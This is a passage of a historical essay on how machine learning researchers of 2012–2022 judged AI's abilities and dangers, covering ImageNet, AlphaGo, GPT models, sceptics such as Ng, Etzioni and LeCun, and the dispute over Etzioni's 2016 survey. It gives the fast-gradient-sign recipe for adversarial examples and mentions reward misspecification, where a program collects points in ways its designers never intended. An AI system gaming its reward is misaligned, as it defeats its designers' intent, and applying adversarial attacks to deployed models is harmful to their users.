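# What machine learning researchers thought about AI's abilities and dangers before generative AI

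## Machine learning in the 2010s and the people who were asked about it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer works out how to do a task from examples, or from trial and error, instead of following rules a programmer has written. In 2010 it was a fairly small academic field. By 2020 it was also an industry, and journalists, officials and social scientists kept asking its researchers what their systems could do, when machines might match human beings, and whether people should be afraid. Their answers differed a good deal. To understand why, it helps to know roughly how the technology works, what the researchers had seen it do, and who they were.

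### How a neural network learns

Nearly every system in this history is a neural network, a long calculation arranged in layers. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the products, applies a simple cut-off and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces another set of numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

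Before training, the weights are random and the scores are useless. Suppose the photograph shows a leopard and the highest score goes to "sofa". A formula measures how far the scores are from the right answer and gives a single number, the error. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, whether raising it a little would raise or lower the error, and the computer changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, pictured the error as a hilly landscape, with each step leading downhill. After enough steps, over a million or so photographs, the network can label leopards in photographs it was not trained on, even though nobody has programmed in anything about spots. It is hard to tell from the weights which features the network uses, and Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, remarked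 that researchers still had only a limited understanding of why deep learning worked.

The leopard is a case of supervised learning: a person has labelled each example with the right answer, and training brings the network's output closer to the labels. Reinforcement learning has no right answers to copy. The system acts, its surroundings change, and from time to time it receives a number called the reward, such as points in a game. Training aims to make the total reward over time as large as possible. The trouble is that a reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. One solution, which the London company DeepMind used, is to have a network estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. If Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, training pulls it towards

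r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that has just come in, s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Credit for a late success thus works its way back, step by step, to the early moves that made it possible. Somebody has to choose the reward, however, and training favours whatever raises it, whether or not the designers would have wanted that. Much of the later argument about danger turns on this point.

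### What researchers saw happen

The decade's first shock came in 2012 at ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled ones. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. A team from the University of Toronto entered a deep network with 60 million weights, trained for five or six days on two video-game graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017). (Some accounts give 16.4%, the figure for the team's entry without extra training data.) *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the Toronto network was the only deep learning entry that year, and that by 2014 nearly all the entries used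 the method. A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the 2015 winner's error rate at 3.57%.

How much the 2012 ImageNet result surprised researchers depended a good deal on their field. Krizhevsky and his co-authors, who won the contest, recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun because it used neural networks, and that most vision researchers thought a vision system had to be designed carefully by hand. This is the winners' account, but the contest's organisers also called 2012 a "turning point" in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and Ahmed and Wahed quote one of them describing the result as an "unexpected outcome". Speech researchers had less reason to be surprised. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recount in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) that deep networks had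 been beating older methods in speech since 2009, and that by 2012 Google was using one for voice search on Android phones.

Video games came next. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a DeepMind system that learned seven Atari games from only the screen image and the score. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. By February 2015 Google had bought DeepMind, and the company had extended the work to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that the new version outdid previous methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional player's level on over half. In Breakout, it learned to tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it. People were impressed that the same design and settings worked for every game,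 though DeepMind had to train a new network for each.

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined deep reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook whose preface dates from 2020, Plaat (2026) recalls that experts in computer games had thought even grandmaster play was at least ten years away. Plaat, who had worked on game-playing programs since his student days, describes an earlier consensus that neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate for games, which a string of master's theses by "stubborn students" had seemed to prove.

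The remaining advances were in language. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that processes each word by drawing on the other words in the passage that are most relevant to it. Transformers can learn by predicting hidden or upcoming words in ordinary text, so nobody has to label the data. In February 2019 the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of passable prose. The company released it in stages, citing the risk of misuse. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights. It could often pick up a new task, such as translating or answering questions, from a few examples typed in with the request, and the paper describing it shared the best-paper award at that year's NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. The design had hardly changed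 since GPT-2, and most of the gain came from scaling, which means using more computing power, data and weights without any new principle.

The AI systems of 2015 were less capable than a list of their successes suggests, because each did only one thing. Even within Atari, the standard methods failed on games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring and pressing buttons at random almost never earns a point. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, made progress only by starting the training from points that human players had already reached. Kumaran and Hassabis imagined asking Google to plan a backpacking trip through Europe as an example of what the technology might do some day. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues included folding laundry in a list of achievements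 still to come, and their questions about the future also covered writing a high-school essay and driving a truck (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

The inventors of deep learning were also open about its weaknesses. As late as 2021, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it needed far more examples than a person does, that it performed poorly when conditions differed from those in training, and that its use for tasks requiring a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy". Researchers who doubted that human-level AI was near could point to these limitations, which the field's most decorated members had acknowledged.

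### Who the practitioners were

Practitioner here means someone who builds machine learning systems or publishes research on them, as opposed to a philosopher, executive or commentator who writes about them. Some people fit both groups. Demis Hassabis, for example, ran DeepMind and also co-authored its Atari research. The distinction matters because many claims about what "AI experts" believed rest on the views of people who neither built these systems nor published research on them.

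*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey of four groups, which 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) pointed out that only 29 of them came from the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. People who go to such a conference usually already think the subject is worth their time, and Walsh noted that this group typically expected human-level machines sooner than the other respondents did.

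A better survey needs a better list of names, but machine learning has no professional register, so researchers are easiest to identify through conferences. Journals matter most in most sciences, but Ahmed and Wahed explain that computer science researchers set the direction of their field mainly at conferences, and that papers there count heavily towards a permanent university post. The two leading general machine learning conferences were NIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which changed its abbreviation to NeurIPS in 2018, and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Irpan (2019) explained in *What Size Should NeurIPS Be?* that people who could go to only one conference a year would choose NeurIPS because everybody else was going. Expert reviewers had approved the papers at both conferences, and the published proceedings listed who wrote them.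 Grace and colleagues therefore took as their population everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and contacted 1,634 authors. Later surveys copied this approach.

A list from these two conferences leaves out many roboticists, many vision and language researchers who published at their own specialist conferences, and engineers who built systems but never wrote a paper, but it includes students who co-authored a single paper. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their respondents represented machine learning and not AI as a whole. The respondents were also fairly new to the field. Their median career in it was six years, so about half had entered in 2010 or later and had seen little except rapid success.

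Attendance at NIPS rose from 1,354 in 2010 to 3,852 in 2015 and 13,000 in 2019, according to the NeurIPS fact sheet (2020). Tickets for the 2018 meeting sold out in 12 minutes, and the organisers switched to a lottery the next year, VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2019) reported. Irpan observed that no doctoral programme was growing nearly as fast as attendance and concluded that the extra people must be coming from industry and data science more broadly.

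Companies were also producing a growing share of the research. Ahmed and Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Before 2012, firms had about the same presence at AI conferences as at others. Afterwards, their share of papers rose at all ten of the leading AI conferences, while other computer science conferences showed no such consistent pattern. Using those other conferences as a comparison, they estimated that the ImageNet result led the largest technology firms to publish 44 additional papers per AI conference per year. Computing power was a large part of the reason, since few universities could pay for it, and salaries were another. Eastwood reports in *Study: Industry Now Dominates AI Research* that about 70% of new AI doctorates were going into industry by the early 2020s, compared with 20% two decades before.

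The researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) mostly accepted corporate work as a legitimate source of academic research, and many who had moved between universities and companies said their own research was much the same as before. A Google employee with a NIPS paper is therefore as much a practitioner as a professor is. But the employee works for a company with products to sell, which may influence their views on whether those products are dangerous. Most respondents to the 2016 survey were still academics, with 82% working in universities and 21% in industry, including some who evidently did both.

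### The period and its three views

The period runs from the ImageNet result of 2012 to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and systems that generate text, images and code began to come into mass use. Its core is the 2010s. Surveys and statements from 2020 to November 2022 are the last record of opinion before ChatGPT, from researchers who had seen GPT-3 when most people outside the field had not. The end date marks a change in opinion as well as in sales. Saphra, Cho and colleagues wrote in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) that the success of ChatGPT and similar systems had set off an "existential crisis" among language researchers, many of whom wondered what was left for them to do. What researchers said after that about the dangers of AI, or about what they had believed all along, is a different kind of evidence from what they said in 2015.

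Müller and Bostrom found opinion already split when they began their survey. Some people worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields, while others ignored the idea or considered it science fiction. By the later 2010s practitioners held three main views. Some thought that machines were so limited, and anything like human-level AI so distant, that nothing useful could be done yet about the danger of losing control of it. Others thought that controlling advanced AI was an unsolved technical problem and that research on it had to start well before such systems existed. Still others thought that the serious harms were already happening, as companies and governments used ordinary systems on people who had little say in it.

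These views concern somewhat different questions, and one person could hold more than one of them. A researcher might think human-level AI was a century away and still be alarmed by police use of face recognition. Another might agree with that timeline but want a few colleagues to start working on control, because the problem could take a century to solve.

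## The view that AI was too limited and too distant to fear

In 2014 and early 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates said publicly that AI might one day threaten humanity. None of them did AI research, so reporters asked people who did. Most of the researchers they quoted were unworried, and some were annoyed. These researchers built systems that could label a photograph or transcribe a sentence, and they saw no way to get from there to a machine that could endanger humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both later changed their minds, also thought human-level AI was a long way off.

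### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

This attitude predated the headlines. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both later became well-known sceptics about the dangers of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), described the two situations as very different. The biologists had needed to deal urgently with a new power to alter genes, while AI researchers openly called the pace of their field "somewhat disappointing".

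The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One group of members suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to nearer problems. Other members discussed possible nearer problems, such as privacy, malicious software that learns about its victims, and who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. The panel also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, which people would now call AI safety research, would be valuable. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely one was.

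Bart Selman, the other chair, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had favoured careful study without urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Selman said that five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had at last begun to see and hear. The field had not anticipated the success of deep learning, Selman added, and many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came. The panel's calm therefore depended partly on an expectation of slow progress, which proved wrong within a few years.

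The official position changed less. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced a new long-running study at Stanford back to the AAAI panel. The study's first report, published in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind" (quoted in Christian, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*). The report added that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals of their own, or was likely to do so soon.

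### Why the sceptics were not afraid

Ng had taught at Stanford and started Google's deep learning group before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He usually began by explaining that commercial AI turned an input, A, into an output, B, such as a photograph into a tag or a recording into a transcript. In Harvard Business School Publishing's *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Now* (2016), he told managers that a system needed tens to hundreds of thousands of tagged pictures to learn to tag photographs, and tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio to learn to transcribe speech. His rule of thumb was that if a typical person could do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or in the near future. Such tasks included checking a security video for suspicious behaviour and judging whether a car was about to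 hit a pedestrian.

Strictly, the one-second rule means only that quick tasks are within AI's reach, though it is easy to read it as ruling out slow ones. AlphaGo was already a problem for that reading, since professionals may think about a Go move for many minutes. It chose its moves by making many quick judgements, each a mapping from a board position to a number, and combining them in a search.

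Ng had a better argument that human-level AI needed new ideas. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that translation programs had read pretty much all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different. Elsewhere he pointed out that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which depends on labelled data. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels, and that nobody could predict when it would come.

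The same answer included his best-known remark on the subject. He wrote that worrying about an evil superintelligence was "like worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars", where nobody had yet landed. In the longer version he gave to Splinter, Ng said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He also argued that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. Colonists may some day die of pollution on Mars, he said, and it sounds callous to ignore them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". An engineer cannot design the ventilation for a Martian city without knowing how the city will be built, and a researcher who does not know how a superintelligent system will work is in much the same position. Unlike the point about distance, this argument would hold even if superintelligence were closer than Ng thought, as long as its design remained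 unknown.

His opponents disputed the analogy's assumption that people would have time to respond after the first signs of danger. A Mars colony would notice crowding decades before it became deadly. If control of an AI system could fail suddenly or irreversibly, waiting for the first signs would be a worse plan for AI than for Mars.

Ng also thought that the fear itself did harm. He wrote that it was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should have been preparing for job losses. He repeated the Mars line at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, just after AlphaGo had won its first game against Lee Sedol. According to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he told the audience that other people were welcome to set up committees on the question, but he did not want to sit on one. He had sat on one in 2009. Most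 of his talk was about work, and he suggested that the government might pay displaced workers to study.

Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research organisation founded by Microsoft's Paul Allen, based his argument less on time than on the difference between intelligence and autonomy. The frightening picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", he wrote in an essay quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, while autonomy, in his sense, is having purposes of one's own and acting on them. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, but it never decides to do a sum. Etzioni thought that making the calculator more intelligent would not change this, and he suspected that people confused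 the two because they were afraid of becoming irrelevant.

Companies also seemed to have little commercial motive to build AI with its own opinions. Ramez Naam, who was not a researcher but had managed some at Microsoft, asked who would buy a self-driving car that had opinions and might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. He wrote this in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a collection of researchers' statements he compiled, which appeared on Marginal Revolution in May 2015.

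Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, also distinguished intelligence from autonomy when he answered questions for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and to dominate one another because evolution favoured ancestors who did. Human intelligence developed alongside those drives, so we tend to assume that any intelligent thing will have them. They argued that because computers haven't been bred to compete for food or mates, a machine could be much more intelligent than we are without wanting to rule us, unless somebody built in that desire.

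These are good arguments against the robot uprising of the films, but weaker ones against the possibility that a system competently pursues a goal its designers worded badly, with bad results. Such a system would need no will of its own or urge to dominate. A small example is a reinforcement learning program that collects points in a way its designers never intended. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, made this possibility the centre of his case for early research. Ng, Etzioni and LeCun spoke of machines "turning evil", acquiring free will or wanting power, which made the worry easier to dismiss.

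The statements collected in 2015 were not a fair sample of the field. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied to Naam with a list of equally eminent researchers who were worried. Its author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, also noted that the two sides recommended nearly the same thing: nobody should panic or ban AI research, and a few bright people should start working on the problem. That description fits the AAAI panel very well but is a little generous to the sceptics, since Ng did not know what those people would work on.

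### What a computer would need to understand one photograph

The public arguments reflected researchers' daily experience with systems that did not work very well. The clearest account of what was missing is *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), a blog post of 22 October 2012 by Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford and later head of AI at Tesla. Karpathy took a funny photograph and asked what a computer would have to know to get the joke.

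According to Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, the picture was taken on 9 August 2010 in a locker room at the University of Texas. Marvin Nicholson, who organised President Obama's trips, is weighing himself, and Obama stands behind him with a toe on the scale. Nicholson has not noticed, and several people in the background are laughing.

To understand the picture, a viewer must recognize that some of the people are reflections in mirrors. One face, only a few pixels across, is Obama's, and the suits around him make that easier to guess. The scale takes up so little of the picture that a viewer identifies it largely from the way a man is standing on it. The viewer must also infer from a flat image that Obama's foot is on top of the scale, and know that pressing on a scale adds force and raises the reading.

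None of this is funny yet. For that, the viewer has to reason about minds. Nicholson is facing away and cannot feel so light a push, so he does not know. People are touchy about their weight, and in a few seconds he will read a number that is too high and be confused. The people behind him foresee this, which is why they are laughing; and it is funnier because the culprit is the president. A person does all of it in about half a second. (It does not require getting everything right. Karpathy took the locker room for a hallway.)

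Karpathy compared this with the tests that vision researchers used. In ImageNet, a program had to give one label to a whole picture, and in another contest it had to draw boxes around objects. He called the state of the field "pathetic" next to the real task. He rejected the idea that more data and a few better training tricks would be enough, because he thought crucial pieces were missing, including any way to collect the relevant knowledge, such as how a scale works. He suspected that a computer would need a body and years of experience in the world before it could interpret a scene as people do.

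In May 2022, ten years later and six months before ChatGPT, a DeepMind researcher, Roman Ring, tried the photograph on Flamingo, a system trained on images and text together. Flamingo could hold a conversation about the picture, but Karpathy was only half impressed. Some answers were wrong, the questions steered it heavily, and it was unclear whether it had understood the joke, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT*. But he thought it was "clearly on track to" do so.

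Flamingo had no body and had learned about weight, embarrassment and presidents from pictures and text, roughly the route Karpathy had rejected in 2012. That is good evidence against his guess about embodiment, though weaker evidence about his list of what a system would have to understand, which remains an excellent description of the problem. The photograph is no longer much use as a test, because it has been on the web for years beside Karpathy's explanation of why it is funny, and a newer model that explained it perfectly might be repeating that explanation. A fair test would need a new picture with an equally indirect joke.

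### Brittleness, data and the charge of alchemy

Some failures were stranger than a missed joke. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google and elsewhere showed that a change too small for a person to see could make a good image classifier give a wildly wrong answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and the usual way of making one reuses the machinery of training. Backpropagation can find how the error depends on each pixel, just as it does for each weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple recipe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

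x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original picture, J is the network's error, and ∇ₓJ gives how steeply the error rises with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and ε is a step too small to notice. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the error. In their best-known example, a network classified the original picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one, which people can't tell from the original, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

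Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Part of a network may multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. If every pixel shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With hundreds of thousands of pixels, that shift can be large even though no single pixel changes visibly.

Adversarial examples showed that a network could match people on a standard test without seeing as people do. For somebody who thought AI too limited to fear, this was further evidence of its limits. But it was also evidence that engineers could not guarantee how their systems would behave, which is a reason to worry as soon as anyone relies on them. Many of the limitations in this part of the record similarly make a system both less powerful and less trustworthy.

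Gary Marcus assembled the fullest list of deep learning's limits in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who had also founded a machine learning company, named ten. He argued that deep learning needed too much data, and that what it learned transferred poorly to new situations. It had no natural way to represent nested structure, such as a clause inside a sentence, and it struggled to infer what a text implied but did not state. Its workings were opaque, and it was hard to combine with existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics. It could not by itself distinguish causes from correlations, and it relied on the world staying largely stable. Its answers were good approximations, but nobody could fully trust them, and it was hard to use in building larger systems that worked reliably. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine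 it with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

Marcus's critique of deep learning (DL) drew a heated reaction. One Reddit reader said it left them "more convinced DL is the future", according to Synced's *Gary Marcus Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Other prominent researchers also had doubts. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued at NIPS the month before that systems with no model of cause and effect could not reach human-level intelligence. Synced also reported that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had agreed at a meeting in Montreal in October 2017 that deep learning research was no longer advancing quickly. The transformer, the design behind most of the progress that followed, had been public since June 2017.

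Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor and one of the most influential figures in machine learning, thought that the discussion about AI was focused on the wrong thing. He opened *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018) with a story from his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a geneticist told the couple that this raised the chance of Down syndrome to one in twenty. A definitive test carried a roughly one in 300 risk of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done a decade earlier with a lower-resolution machine, and he believed that the newer machine was picking up more visual noise. The couple declined the test and had a healthy girl, but Jordan reckoned that other parents were getting the same advice every day and that some babies had died needlessly.

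The story involves data gathered in one place and used in another, and a system of machines and people that nobody had designed as a whole. The technology in it already existed and was not intelligent. Jordan wanted a new branch of engineering for such systems, comparable to civil or chemical engineering. He contrasted this with "human-imitative AI", the attempt to build something that thinks like a person. He thought progress on that had been limited, and that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the problems he cared about. He therefore agreed with Ng that superintelligence was a distraction, but he was not reassuring about the technology already in use.

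A similar complaint had caused a stir at NIPS in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley had won a test-of-time award for an earlier paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made real discoveries, in metallurgy and glass-making for example, while holding a false theory of what they were doing. Alchemy might be good enough for a photo-sharing service, he said, but researchers were now building systems that affected health care and public debate.

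In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's charge insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued that useful devices have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He had a personal reason to feel strongly about this. Machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, he wrote, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although in practice it often did. He compared insisting on methods with a theory to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

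The two sides agreed on more than the quarrel suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Rahimi mainly wanted better experiments, controlled like those in physics, and more effort to explain why a method worked. He also withdrew part of one example. A colleague's training run had failed because of an ordinary software bug, in which a change in rounding turned 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. LeCun accepted that the field needed a better understanding of its methods, and nobody in the exchange claimed to have one already.

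LeCun's history lesson weakens a common sceptical argument, that human-level AI was distant because nobody understood intelligence well enough to build it. If engineers regularly build things they do not understand, the lack of a theory is poor evidence that success is far away. The people who eventually succeed may also be unable to say why the system works or when it will fail.

### The dispute over Etzioni's survey

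In 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a survey. He was irritated by the attention given to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and by the surveys of researchers that Bostrom cited in it. In March the AAAI, on Etzioni's behalf, asked 193 of its Fellows when they thought "we will achieve" superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Fellow is a rank for people who have made significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of them replied, or 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

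Of the 80 people who answered Etzioni's survey, six expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it to take longer, and 20 said it would never arrive. Etzioni published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under a headline that said the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted both the 54 and the 20, or 92.5% of respondents, as supporting his view.

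Stuart Russell, one of the fifty-four, was astonished at the view attributed to him. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had asked only for a date, not about any threat. Bostrom's survey had asked about harm, and they reported that more than half of the much-cited researchers who answered that question saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

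They also argued that a distant date did not weaken Bostrom's case. He had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the respondents to his own survey gave too little probability to late dates. They drew a comparison with climate change, since most people believe its worst effects are decades away and nobody concludes that it is harmless. They added that Etzioni could just as fairly have written a headline that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

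Etzioni had also complained that people who predicted doom ignored the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense, because an engineer who studies how a nuclear reactor might melt down is not denying that electricity is useful. They ended with a warning about experts who are sure that something will not happen. Their example was Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

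The magazine printed Etzioni's reply, dated 2 November 2016, underneath. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He was glad everyone agreed that the risk should be judged by data, which his article had supplied, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that they disagreed on the rest and that "time will tell". He did not respond to the objection that he had asked about timing but reported the answers as an opinion about danger.

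That objection is decisive against the headline, but the survey is still limited evidence about when researchers expected superintelligence. The Fellows were senior, many had made their names with methods other than deep learning, and more than half of those asked did not reply. The most popular answer also covers a very wide range, since someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have ticked the same box as someone who expected it in 3000. Only the twenty who chose "never" gave an answer that bears directly on danger, because superintelligence cannot harm anyone if it is never built. Dafoe and Russell's own evidence is not strong either. Most of the hundred most-cited authors had never answered Bostrom's survey, and someone who gives a bad outcome a 15% chance may still think a good one is much more likely.

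### Which of the claims have lasted

The view that AI was too limited and too distant to fear combined three claims: that the systems of the day were limited, that they would remain so for decades, and that work on the danger was therefore premature. People who held the view seldom separated these claims, though some have held up much better than others.

Etzioni was right when he wrote in December 2014 that no program could pass a fourth-grade science test, and he knew this because his institute was trying to build one. By 2019 the institute had succeeded. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that their system correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade exam. This progress shows that a list of what AI cannot do now reveals little about what it will be able to do in five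 years.

The forecast has done badly, at least as Ng made it. He spoke of hundreds of years, but the breakthrough in learning without labels that he hoped for arrived within about four, when researchers trained transformers to predict words in ordinary text. Ng was right about the mechanism, since these models still turn A into B, where A is a passage and B is the next piece of it. But the mechanism allows much more than photo tagging suggested, because each output can become part of the next input, which lets a model carry out a long task in many short steps. By June 2026 Karpathy, who had found the outlook so depressing in 2012, was telling people that they could ask a new model for almost anything, including custom-made applications and "giant research projects" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

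Etzioni's "more than 25 years" is harder to judge, because 25 years from his survey is 2041. In 2020 he proposed some earlier signs, which he called "canaries", that would show human-level AI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises them: computers that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success on limited tests of language understanding such as Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that only common sense can resolve. Selman had used one, credited to Etzioni, to illustrate what machines could not do. In it, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the reader has to decide whether "it" is the ball or the table. Language models were already getting more than 90% of the standard set right in 2019, the year before Etzioni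 proposed his canaries. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

Some people who know the systems well still think human-level AI is some way off. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy put it about ten years away and called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. A decade is a short time to solve a hard control problem, so a researcher who gives that estimate cannot use the Mars analogy. Ng's observation about translation still holds in that models are trained on far more text than any person reads and presumably learn differently, but it no longer follows that they must perform worse.

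The arguments about AI's motives did not depend on when capable AI would arrive. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is as sound as it was in 2014, and LeCun may well be right that a machine has no wish to dominate unless training or design puts one there. But the distinction is less reassuring than it was. Naam assumed that customers would want capable machines with no initiative, yet companies found a large market for systems that take a broad instruction, decide on the steps themselves and act on them for hours. Etzioni was right that autonomy would not emerge from intelligence by accident, but engineers added it because it was useful.

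There were two main reasons for thinking that work on the danger was premature. The first, that advanced AI was a long way off, largely no longer applies. The second was Ng's point that nobody can make a system safe without knowing what it will be like, and shorter timelines don't refute that. The only way to answer it was to produce research in the 2010s that would still be useful for systems nobody had yet designed, and a small number of practitioners had begun to try.

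## The view that control of advanced AI needed research already

Stuart Russell, who disputed Etzioni's survey in 2016, had published his own case for early research in 2014. He was hard to dismiss as an outsider, because he had co-written the textbook that a large share of AI students learned from. His argument was about how machines choose their actions, and it did not depend on when anyone would build a powerful one. Other researchers then tried to turn the worry into experiments that a doctoral student could run on existing systems. Some of them also thought that human-level AI might arrive fairly soon, mainly through bigger networks and more computing power, but this was a separate belief that several of the best-known advocates of early research did not share.

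### Russell's argument

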